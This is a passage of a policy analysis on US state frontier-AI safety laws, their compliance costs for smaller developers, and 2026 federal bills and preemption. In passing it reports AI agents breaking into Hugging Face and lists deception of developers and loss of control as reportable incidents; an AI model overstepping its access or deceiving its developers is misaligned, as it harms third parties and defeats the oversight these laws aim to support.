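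The European Commission's 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act estimated the cost of a different set of duties, those for high-risk AI systems. It drew on a study the Commission had commissioned, which multiplied the estimated time for each task by an hourly cost. For a system costing about €170,000, the Commission put compliance at €6,000 to €7,000 and checking that compliance at another €3,000 to €7,500. The study estimated that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up.

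Those figures concern uses such as screening job applicants, and the Commission was defending its own proposal, but they still show why fixed costs matter. A €330,000 system would be ruinous for a company selling one €170,000 product, but it is only about 0.5% of the cost of an $80 million training run.

New York has budgeted $10.4 million for its own work implementing the RAISE Act, and large developers will repay that cost.

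The following invented budget estimates the cost of complying with all three state laws for a year once the Illinois audit begins. Computing costs 40 cents per 10^18 operations, and staff and lawyers cost an average of $200 an hour. The fees are based on the assumption that ten large developers split New York's $10.4 million equally and that Illinois charges the same amount.

| | Mid-sized developer | Large developer |
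|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $200 million | $2 billion |
| Computing for its main training run | $80 million | $400 million |
| Legal review | 200 hours | 600 hours |
| Transparency reports for two models | 40 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Incident procedures, employee duties and checks on public statements | 260 hours | 1,600 hours |
| Safety framework | None | 2,000 hours |
| Quarterly summaries of internal use | None | 800 hours |
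| Total staff cost | $100,000 | $1.2 million |
| Independent audit | None | $1.5 million |
| State fees | None | $2.1 million |
| Total | $100,000 | $4.8 million |
| Share of training cost | About 0.1% | 1.2% |

The hours and the audit price are guesses, but the conclusion about the mid-sized company does not depend on their being exact. If its work took ten times as long, the total would be $1 million, or 1.25% of the training run's cost. The budget leaves out safety tests because the state laws do not prescribe any and most large developers already run them.

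The revenue threshold keeps the mid-sized company from having to pay the large developer's $4.8 million, which would equal 6% of its training cost. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 set the threshold at $100 million and would have treated this company as large.

Delaying a model's release could cost a developer more than the paperwork. If a new model earned the large developer $10 million a week, a two-week delay would cost $20 million, about four times its yearly compliance bill. The enacted laws set no waiting period, and a developer may publish its transparency report when it releases the model. For a law that required outside testing before release, the delay would have to be estimated separately.

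### Open models and other people's changes

The objection was stronger for open models. Early versions of SB 1047 exempted "derivative" models, including unmodified copies, from most duties. A developer could have copied its own model onto other machines and claimed that the copy was exempt. The Assembly committee closed this loophole in June 2024 by making developers responsible for their models and the derivatives. But the change also made them responsible for copies that other people had downloaded and altered, unless the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

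The committee itself doubted that a developer could guarantee the safety of every version below that limit. It cited leaked, possibly unreliable figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance indicated that a model's behavior could begin to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. That is one token for every 65 million in the original training:

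13 trillion ÷ 200,000 = 65 million

The fine-tuning limit, by contrast, was nearly a third of the computing needed for the smallest covered model. Someone else could therefore have changed a model a great deal while the original developer remained responsible for it. The comparison shows how little work it might take to remove a safeguard, though a change in behavior is not necessarily dangerous.

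The final bill required developers to take reasonable care, not to guarantee safety. Even so, a developer whose model became dangerous without its safeguards would have struggled to publish the weights lawfully. Open-source developers were right that the bill could have stopped some releases, though not the release of a large model that remained reasonably safe after modification.

The shutdown requirement caused more alarm than its final wording justified. The California Chamber of Commerce read an earlier version as requiring developers to build a shutdown switch into the model itself. No developer can reliably switch off a copy running on a stranger's computer, so requiring this would have amounted to a ban on publishing weights. The committee limited the duty to derivatives the developer controlled and explained that the switch could be in the hardware that trained or ran the model. A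 university that had downloaded a model would have kept a working copy even if the developer shut down its own.

The enacted laws impose no shutdown duty and do not ban dangerous releases. Publishing a model's weights counts as deployment, so the developer must publish a transparency report. Ordinary negligence law also still applies.

The trade groups that commented on SB 53 asked California to state that a developer's duties do not extend to models that unaffiliated parties have substantially modified. The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), filed on May 19, contained such a clause. It would have excluded whoever originally trained a model from the definition of a frontier developer "when an unaffiliated person creates a modified or derivative version", but the enacted definition omits the clause.

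The idea behind the clause was sound, but the wording was too broad. Under a literal reading, a company could have stopped being a frontier developer, even for its original model, as soon as somebody fine-tuned a copy. A drafter who borrows the clause should add "with respect to that version".

Incident reporting raises a smaller difficulty. If someone else alters a copy of a developer's model and that copy loses control and injures somebody, the laws do not specify whether the incident still pertains to one of the original developer's models. Requiring a report only when the developer learns of the incident keeps the burden low, because a small open-source company would not have to monitor every copy.

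### Costs passed on by large companies

A start-up with no duties under the law could still pay more if its supplier raised prices. In the hypothetical budget, the large developer's compliance costs equal 0.24% of its revenue. If it passed on the whole amount, a customer paying $100,000 a year would pay another $240. The start-up would be harmed much more if its supplier withheld a model.

SB 1047 could have led a company to withhold the weights of a dangerous model. The enacted laws give companies little reason to withhold a model from the three states, which together produce about a quarter of US economic output. A company that did so would lose those customers and save little compared with what it spends on training the model.

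Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that SB 1047 gave special treatment to the largest companies' models and others built on them, which would lead to fewer independent models. The June 2024 text did favor building on an existing model, because a start-up that lightly fine-tuned an established company's model left most duties with that company, while one that trained its own covered model took on all of them. But the difference mattered only to start-ups able to spend more than $100 million on computing, and the cost of the duties would probably have been a minor factor in their decision whether to train their own model.

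### Cheaper computing and more states

More companies will have duties as the price of computing falls. At 40 cents per 10^18 operations, a company reaches the 10^26 threshold after spending $40 million. If the price halves, it reaches the threshold after spending $20 million. SB 1047's cost test would have exempted a company at either level of spending, while the enacted laws cover it but require much less than SB 1047 would have.

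The enacted laws also do not adjust the $500 million revenue threshold for inflation. With inflation of 3% a year, $500 million in ten years would buy what $372 million buys today, so the full set of duties would apply to companies that are smaller in real terms. Drafters can avoid this by having the threshold adjust automatically.

Differences between state rules are a modest burden so far. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the three laws "substantially harmonized" and says they have effectively created a national standard. For a smaller developer, the main differences are the deadlines for reporting incidents and the offices that receive the reports. It can write one report within 72 hours and send it to the offices in all three states. SB 53 also stops California's cities and counties from adding their own rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

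The burden would grow if other states adopted conflicting definitions, because a developer could not solve that problem by meeting the earliest deadline. The current laws only partly reduce the burden. California and New York may accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incidents, and Illinois must designate federal rules that meet its conditions. No state accepts a report made under another state's law, although doing so would be an easy way to save smaller companies work.

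Illinois also makes its recognition of federal rules less useful to smaller developers by accepting a rule only if it requires large developers to undergo independent audits similar to the state's. If Congress passed a good incident-reporting law without audits, a small developer could not rely on it in Illinois, even though the state does not require small developers to be audited. The legislature could fix this by applying the audit condition only to large developers.

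### The safety gap

The main argument against exempting smaller companies is that a developer's revenue has little to do with what its model can do or how much harm it could cause. If a start-up with $40 million in revenue trained a frontier model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen, it would have to publish the languages the model supports but would not have to test for that danger.

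The trade groups opposing SB 53 argued that the law should focus on the risk of the model instead of the size of the developer. They quoted the California working group's warning that small companies "can develop hugely influential and potentially risky foundation models". Their position is consistent if they favor light duties for everyone. But their members include large technology companies, which would benefit if smaller rivals had to bear the same costs.

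SB 53's findings describe a narrower exemption than the one the legislature enacted. The findings refer to "avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", but the revenue test also exempts a smaller company at the frontier, whose model may be as capable as any in the world.

A better division would base safety duties on the model and administrative duties on revenue. Every frontier developer would assess the listed catastrophic risks before release and publish a short summary. Only large developers would pay state fees, hire a yearly auditor and file quarterly reports. If the assessment cost the hypothetical mid-sized company $400,000, the company's total bill would rise to $500,000, which is about 0.6% of the $80 million it spends on its training run and an amount it can reasonably afford.

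### Help for smaller developers

The exemptions help smaller developers more than anything else in the enacted laws. All three states also let a developer put the required information in a system card, so it doesn't have to write the same facts twice. A right to correct errors would be reasonable for a missing item in a transparency report, but it should not excuse a company that hides an incident.

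SB 1047's June 2024 draft went further in some respects. It required developers selling access to covered models to publish uniform prices and prohibited unlawful discrimination in granting access. These rules could have helped start-ups that feared a large supplier would favor its partners. The draft also gave the open-source community one of five seats on the Board of Frontier Models and called for an advisory committee to study incentives, including tax credits, for open-source developers whose models the bill did not cover.

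SB 53 kept another idea from the earlier bill, a public computing cluster called CalCompute. A 14-member consortium would design the cluster, which would preferably be housed within the University of California, and report to the legislature by January 1, 2027. The law requires the plan to widen access to computing, which many academic researchers cannot afford at the scale they need.

But this part of SB 53 takes effect only when the legislature funds it. The UC CalCompute Coalition, which campaigns for the funding, reported that as of May 2026 the state had not appointed the consortium because the legislature had not provided the money. Even if the state budget provided it in July, the members would have had only six months to produce a plan. A plan also provides no computing, so CalCompute cannot yet count as compensation for the law's burdens.

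Senator Edly-Allen's SB 3312, which the Illinois General Assembly received in February 2026, similarly included a consortium to develop a public cloud called ILCompute. Her May amendment to SB 315 contained no such program. A legislature that wants public computing to offset the cost of compliance should fund it in the same bill and reserve some of the computing for safety testing by smaller developers.

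### What has happened since SB 53 took effect

Large developers have kept releasing frontier models since January 2026. In February OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and both have released newer models since. Both companies supported the Illinois law, which added a yearly audit, and in August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. This is strong evidence against the prediction that disclosure duties would drive the leading companies away.

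OpenAI's releases are much weaker evidence about smaller companies. A legislator cannot tell from them whether a start-up abandoned a training run, moved it abroad or decided to fine-tune an existing model instead. Falling computing prices and changes in investment could also hide a small effect of the law in either direction.

Official records will not be enough to measure the burden on smaller developers. New York and Illinois will list only the large developers that register, and California's yearly incident summaries will not show how many hours companies spent on compliance. Transparency reports will identify smaller developers that release a frontier model, but not those that decided against training one.

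California could collect better evidence through the Department of Technology's yearly review of the law's definitions, which already requires input from industry and the open-source community. The department could ask frontier developers of every size how many hours each duty took and what they paid outside advisers. It should also survey companies that considered training a frontier model but chose not to, because a survey of only those that went ahead would miss the companies most affected by the burden.

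## Deciding whether the national government sets the standard

Congress could replace the three state laws with a single national one. Several federal proposals from 2026 would do that, but Congress had passed none of them by early December.

Under the Constitution, federal law overrides conflicting state law, a rule called preemption. Congress can specify which state laws a federal law displaces. If it doesn't, courts ask whether a developer can obey both laws and whether the state law obstructs Congress's goals. A preemption clause can set a ceiling, which stops states from requiring more than the federal law does, or a floor, which displaces only weaker state rules.

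### The proposals of 2026

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called *The Great American AI Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). In July they turned its frontier provisions into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Trahan outlined a rewrite in November.

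In the Senate, Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz negotiated a bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Republican Marsha Blackburn proposed the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. Democrats Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*.

| Proposal | Main duty | Who is covered | Who checks | Sanction | Effect on state law |
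|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft (June) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents | Frontier developers with revenue above $50 million, with more duties for large ones | Licensed verifiers, every six months | Up to $1 million per violation per day | Three-year bar on laws "specifically regulating" model development |
| FRONTIER Act (July) | The same, plus assessment of whether risk is acceptable | Frontier developers, in three tiers | Yearly auditor for large developers; licensed verifiers for very large ones | Up to $1 million per violation per day; suspension orders | Bars state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, with no end date |
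| Trahan's rewrite (November) | Adds wider incident reporting and rules on AI that helps build new AI | Full text not released | Auditors, with added duties | Full text not released | Displaces only less protective state laws |
| Senate negotiators' draft (September) | Design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks | Developers of the most advanced models | Under negotiation | Government may block a release | Overrides state AI laws |
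| Blackburn's proposal | Care to prevent foreseeable harm to users | AI developers, with extra duties for large frontier developers | Homeland Security receives reports on catastrophic risk | Lawsuits by officials and injured people | Displaces state rules on catastrophic risk; keeps general law |
| Warner, Schatz and Kim's bill | Share new models with the government before release | Developers of new models | A safety board in the Commerce Department | At least $100,000 a day in Warner's similar July bill | No preemption reported |

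Other bills deal with narrower problems. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require developers of advanced systems to be able to shut them down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

### From the June draft to the July bill

The Great American AI Act draft had 45 sections, on subjects including school lessons and layoffs. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's frontier provisions closely followed the state laws, with some changes. Developers would have had to report incidents that injured nobody, but they would have had 15 days to do so. The definition of a reportable incident left out models that deceive their developers.

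The FRONTIER Act has a better definition of an incident than any state has enacted. It restores deception to the list of reportable incidents and covers any theft of model weights and any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone gets hurt. OpenAI would therefore very probably have had to report its agents' break-in at Hugging Face, which California's law did not cover. The Act also shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours after the developer has facts supporting a reasonable belief that an incident occurred.

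The federal bill divides developers by their revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. A "large" developer had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI. A "very large" one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. The spending test would cover well-funded start-ups but miss a company with $2 billion in yearly revenue that spends $300 million a year on AI, because its three-year total is $900 million. State law requires that company to have a safety framework, but the federal bill would not.

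The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, could raise these thresholds and the compute threshold but could not lower them. If a cheap model turned out to be dangerous, the office would have to ask Congress to extend the law to its developer.

### When the federal bill treats risk as acceptable

The FRONTIER Act treats mitigation of catastrophic risk as acceptable if it ensures that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its "level of catastrophic risk". An assessor must consider the probability and size of both. This is clearer than the first RAISE Act's ban on "unreasonable risk", which listed no factors to weigh. But the FRONTIER Act does not specify whose benefits count, or whether they include a company's profits.

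The test is also weaker than reasonable care in one respect. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $100 billion catastrophe, an expected loss of $1 billion. A $5 million filter would cut that chance to 0.1%.

| Test | Comparison | Does the developer need the filter? |
|---|---|---|
| Hand test | $5 million cost against $900 million of expected loss saved | Yes |
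| FRONTIER Act | $20 billion in benefits against $1 billion in expected loss | No |

Under the Hand test, a developer must take any precaution that costs less than the expected harm it prevents. The federal test compares the model's total benefits with its total risk, so a very useful model could pass even if its developer left out cheap safeguards. A drafter could fix this by adding the Hand test as a second requirement.

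A larger gap in the bill is that no clause directly requires a developer to reach the acceptable level. A very large developer must hire a verifier to assess whether it has reached that level, and must then describe the corrective steps it "has taken or intends to take". The bill does not list failure to take those steps as a violation.

*Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) criticized the June draft for much the same weakness. The July bill orders the Under Secretary to make rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might supply the missing duty. But Bullock warned that courts have become skeptical of agencies that read such powers broadly. One sentence in the statute requiring developers to achieve acceptable mitigation would be safer.

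### Licensed verifiers

The yearly auditor for large developers would check whether a company had followed its own framework, as in Illinois. The licensed verifier for very large developers would judge whether the framework and safeguards were good enough. A company with a weak biology test could pass the audit and still get a critical assessment from the verifier.

To get a license, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit its methods for approval. At least every six months, it would send its findings to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not delay or edit them first. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that response was adequate. If the verifier later discovered something that undermined a favorable finding, it would have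 seven days to report it.

Bullock argues that without such oversight, auditors paid by developers will compete to be the least troublesome. Licensing would reduce that pressure, although developers would still choose their verifiers. A verifier could lose its license if models it had approved failed the test of acceptable risk, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. This would give verifiers a reason to be strict, and perhaps to recommend more precautions than necessary.

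Victims could rarely sue a verifier over a catastrophe, because they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that its willful misconduct caused a death or serious physical injury. The main check on a careless verifier would therefore be the threat of losing its license, which depends on the Commerce Department paying attention. Bullock notes that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally signaled skepticism about AI safety concerns.

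The policy director of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that the June draft's audits could put trade secrets and private records at risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The July bill offers what seems a fair compromise on this. Developers could impose confidentiality rules on verifiers and redact the published reports, but officials could see the full versions.

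### The power to suspend a model

The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a frontier model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The power would cover developers of every size. The Secretary could act immediately and defend the order afterwards, whereas SB 1047 would have required the attorney general to persuade a judge first.

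Suppose the Secretary served a provisional order on March 1. The developer could apply for a hearing by March 11, and the Secretary would have to decide within 30 days of receiving the application. The provisional order would lapse by April 15 unless a final order had replaced it. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making a new finding.

Courts could review the order before it became final only on constitutional grounds. A developer earning $10 million a week from the model could therefore lose about $64 million before a judge considered whether the order was justified. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) emphasizes that the Secretary would have to justify the order at the hearing, but the Secretary or an appointee would also run that hearing. A short right of appeal to a court after the first week would be a reasonable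 addition.

Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation could bring up to ten years in prison. These penalties are far heavier than any in the state laws.

The bill's definition of "imminent" needs to be clearer. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, but a catastrophic risk is only a possibility of harm. Any model that could help make a weapon might therefore pose a "present" risk, even if an attack was years away. A court would probably read the definition more narrowly, but a drafter could avoid the dispute by requiring evidence that the harm itself may occur before ordinary enforcement could prevent it.

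### Duties of care in the Senate

The Senate negotiators' draft would have created an explicit duty of care. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report, sourced partly to two Senate aides, that companies would have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the draft, the government could block certain unsafe models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over who would run the safety tests.

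If the final text used those words, it would be less clear than SB 1047. A company can sincerely have the goal of preventing a catastrophe and still choose poor safeguards. The California committee had a similar concern that "refrain" required only a best effort. SB 1047 also gave courts four factors for judging reasonable care. The duty the aides described is narrower than ordinary negligence because it is tied to catastrophic risk.

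Blackburn's proposal is closer to negligence law. According to her office's summary, AI developers would owe a duty of care in designing, developing and operating their products, to prevent and reduce foreseeable harm to users. Foreseeability is a familiar test, but covering only users is a serious limit for a frontier law. The duty would not extend to a stranger killed by a pathogen that a user made, although ordinary negligence law protects such a person. A statute copying this wording should therefore refer to harm to "any person".

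Neither version is clearer than the best state draft, and both leave open how much risk a developer may accept.

### Early access for the government

A bill from Senators Warner, Schatz and Kim would require developers to share new models with the federal government before public release. The senators tried to force a vote on it, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026).

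Warner had introduced a similar bill in July, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026) describes mandatory testing before deployment and voluntary incident reporting. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) a model's weights and technical details at least 21 days before release. A developer that failed to comply would owe at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available.

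That minimum comes to $700,000 a week, or 7% of the revenue from a model earning $10 million a week, so it would deter few large companies unless a court imposed more. Early access can reveal a danger in time to act, but someone has to decide what test result should stop a release. The government would also need to protect the weights, since a collection of every new frontier model would attract spies.

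### Which state duties would survive

The June draft would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Bullock found no earlier federal statute with that phrase and thought courts would probably read it to cover more than the three frontier laws. He called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful overall because of this clause.

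The FRONTIER Act would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. Most of SB 53, the final RAISE Act and SB 315 falls within these areas. The FRONTIER Act would preserve generally applicable laws that do not target AI developers, so a victim could still sue for negligence.

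The word "new" is open to dispute. California could argue that its 2025 duties are not new, while a developer could argue that any duty beyond the federal ones is new. Congress should either replace the word with a date or list the state laws it intends to displace.

The list also omits a duty to make models safe. A state could plausibly still ban the release of a model that creates an unreasonable risk, although a developer would argue that the ban obstructs the federal scheme. If the ban survived, the bill would displace the disclosure laws that companies accepted but leave room for the care standard they opposed. State protections for employees who report dangers would probably survive too, which matters because the July bill contains none of its own.

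A more immediate problem is that the federal duty to publish a framework would start a year after enactment, but the preemption clause has no delayed start. California could therefore lose the power to enforce its own framework duty up to a year before the federal duty began. A drafter can prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

### One national rule or several state ones

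Companies sell the same model in every state, so they have good reason to want one set of definitions and deadlines. Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), argued at a December panel that inconsistent rules burden smaller businesses most. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports him saying that the real question was whether the country had "a harmonized national approach or not".

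His association estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that the group, using its own assumptions, expects from faster AI adoption. The estimate covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is very weak evidence about the cost of three frontier laws that largely copy one another.

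The better argument for federal law, which Bullock makes, is that the federal government has far more staff, money and experience with complex rules than any state, and that only it can realistically handle the national security side. Building that expertise takes years, so he wants Congress to start before an emergency. Federal rules could also set a minimum quality for safety frameworks. xAI's framework, which Bullock calls "barebones", satisfies California's law even though it describes the company's practices only in general terms.

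Opponents of preemption reply that only the state laws now give American developers binding duties written for catastrophic risk. If Congress displaced those laws and the Commerce Department then wrote weak rules, states could not fill the gap. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this concern by letting state attorneys general receive reports and sue under the federal law, but they could enforce only what that law required.

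States can also act faster. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, told the December panel that "three years is a lifetime in AI". He and 202 other state lawmakers had signed a letter in June against the three-year freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). His objection is stronger against the July bill, whose preemption never expires. But Fiefia thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, so he isn't defending every state frontier law.

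A federal floor would give companies a national minimum without taking away stronger state protections. Trahan's November outline adopts one, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told the panel that Congress should match the strongest state protections. But companies would still face different state rules above the floor, and someone would have to decide which law was stronger. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident but usually requires an injury first. A federal rule allowing 15 days with no injury requirement would be slower but cover more events. Congress could avoid this problem by comparing the laws duty by duty and letting a state apply its shorter deadline to the wider federal list of incidents.

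### Complying through an equivalent federal rule

The states have prepared for a federal law that leaves their own laws in place. Under SB 53, California can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as its own. A developer may then declare that it will meet the state duty by following the federal rule. A developer that makes this declaration and then breaks the federal rule also violates the state law.

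New York and Illinois adapted this approach. New York added a requirement for a copy of the federal report, and Illinois added a condition that the federal rule include similar audits.

The FRONTIER Act's incident rule would probably qualify in New York, since it has the same 72-hour deadline and covers more events. It is less certain that the bill would qualify in Illinois. Its yearly audit is similar, but some companies that Illinois would audit spend too little on AI to be covered by the federal bill. These clauses would matter most if the federal law set a floor or had no preemption clause. The July version would remove most of the state duties.

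### The order against state AI laws

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. President Trump has since tried to restrain the states without Congress. That December he signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

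An executive order directs federal officials but does not repeal state statutes, so the task force has to persuade a court that a state law violates the Constitution or conflicts with federal law. xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which dealt with discrimination by automated systems, not catastrophic risk. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, Colorado replaced the act with a weaker one based on notice, so the case set no precedent on the frontier laws.

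Political pressure may work sooner. In February the White House wrote to a Utah Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it did not pass the Senate.

The White House argued in March that a "patchwork of conflicting state laws" would undermine innovation. Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump’s AI Moratorium* (2026) reports that Schatz and five other senators responded with the GUARDRAILS Act, which would stop Trump's order from taking effect. Schatz argued that states should not lose money for protecting the public while Congress decides what to do.

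### Federal action on models without a statute

In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary review of frontier models before release. Bullock describes an NSA-led program to evaluate how well the models can carry out cyberattacks. According to an October analysis in Lawfare, the government seeks access up to 30 days before release, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement.

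The government soon compelled a developer to act anyway. On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to stop Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. This forced the company to withdraw the model from everyone. Lawfare reports that access returned on July 1.

In September six companies joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on December 3 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

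These measures can reduce risk, but they do not set a legal standard of care. Companies can decline the June review or leave the accord without breaking a safety law. The export controls were binding, but Commerce had not published a safety test that Anthropic could have applied before release. In August, Warner and four other Democratic senators complained of "opaque standards" for judging models (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026).

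A statute would tell developers in advance what they had to do, and would limit officials as well as companies. The FRONTIER Act would make its suspension procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Under the act, the June 12 action would have needed written reasons and a hearing if it was based on that risk. Officials could still try to use export law by giving a different reason.

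The accord might still acquire some legal force if it makes outside audits an industry custom that plaintiffs can cite in negligence cases.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. They will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. A federal safety law will therefore need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes. In September Trump called the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", but he signed the White House accord two weeks later.

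The FRONTIER Act was still in committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lau and colleagues report that Trahan may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the rewrite. Losing its Republican co-author would make the bill harder to enact under a Republican president, even though a Democratic House could pass it without Republican votes.

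In September Semafor reported the view that the Senate negotiators' bill was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. That chance is now nearly gone. Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a seat in the House and can pursue the subject there. He wants independently verified safety standards and fines for violating them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). That would create the enforceable safety duty that the FRONTIER Act lacks.

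In Britain, Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that agreement on international principles should come before a dedicated AI bill, Business Quarter reported in December.

American states may legislate before either national government does. Democrats gained full control of six more states in November. Fiefia, who has now been elected to the Utah Senate, plans to reintroduce his bill in the coming session.
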